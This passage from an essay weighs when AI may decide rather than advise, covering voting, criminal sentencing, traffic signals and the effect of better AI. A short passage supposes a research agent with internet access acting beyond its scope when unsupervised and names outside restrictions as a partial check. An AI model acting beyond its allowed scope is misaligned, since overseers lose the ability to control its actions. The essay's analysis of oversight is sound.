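| Voting | Passes if voters use several sources | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
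| Criminal sentencing | Not shown to help | Fails | Fails | Advice could pass, and so could a default that defendants choose |
| Traffic signals | Passes | Passes | Passes through the highway authority | Queues would be shorter, with the same verdict |

Letting an AI do more than advise on the choice of a partner fails the test wherever people value having chosen each other. Letting it fill in ballots fails for a related reason, because citizens would no longer be settling anything together. If Rondel is right that sound results can't fully explain democracy's authority, better ballots wouldn't make up for that loss. Even advice on voting needs care, because many voters may ask the same model. If ten million people consulted it and a slight bias changed the votes of one in a hundred, 100,000 votes would shift.

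Criminal sentencing is the only decision in the table for which even advice doesn't yet pass. The closest good evidence concerns bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Wisconsin trial that gave a judge a computer's risk assessment in some cases but not others. The assessments didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following them alone would generally have been worse. They came from a simple scoring system, so modern AI might do better. But predicting whether someone will reoffend settles only part of what their sentence should be, and a person facing prison has a strong claim to have the decision made by someone accountable for it.

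Traffic signals pass at every level. Drivers need one source that everybody follows, hardly anyone minds not choosing when to stop, and the highway authority has the standing to direct them. If AI software times the lights badly, drivers wait longer, but they still do better by obeying than by negotiating at each junction. The safeguard against conflicting green lights also doesn't depend on the AI. A separate device in American signal cabinets checks for them and switches the junction to flashing signals if it finds any.

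### What better AI would change

A better AI would change a failing verdict only if the decision failed because of the AI's judgement. That is partly true of diagnosis, so the verdict on binding diagnosis is the one in the table most likely to change. It is also true of driving in places and weather where driverless cars have no record yet. In both cases, people would also have to be able to find out that the AI had improved, for example by seeing trial results.

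Some verdicts would change with other kinds of improvement. A research agent could become much better at science and still be unfit to work unsupervised, because staying within its scope is a separate ability. Restrictions like the device in the signal cabinet can partly make up for a lack of that ability, but nobody can list everything a research agent with internet access shouldn't do, the way engineers can list the few dangerous combinations of lights at a junction.

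Better AI would make no difference where the choice has to be the person's own, or where the AI lacks standing to decide. Even a perfect adviser on AI policy would need somebody with the right to adopt its advice. In these cases, only a change in people's attitudes or decisions would change the results of the checks. This could happen if a society stopped caring whether spouses chose each other, or if its citizens voted to let a system set certain rules and kept the power to withdraw it.
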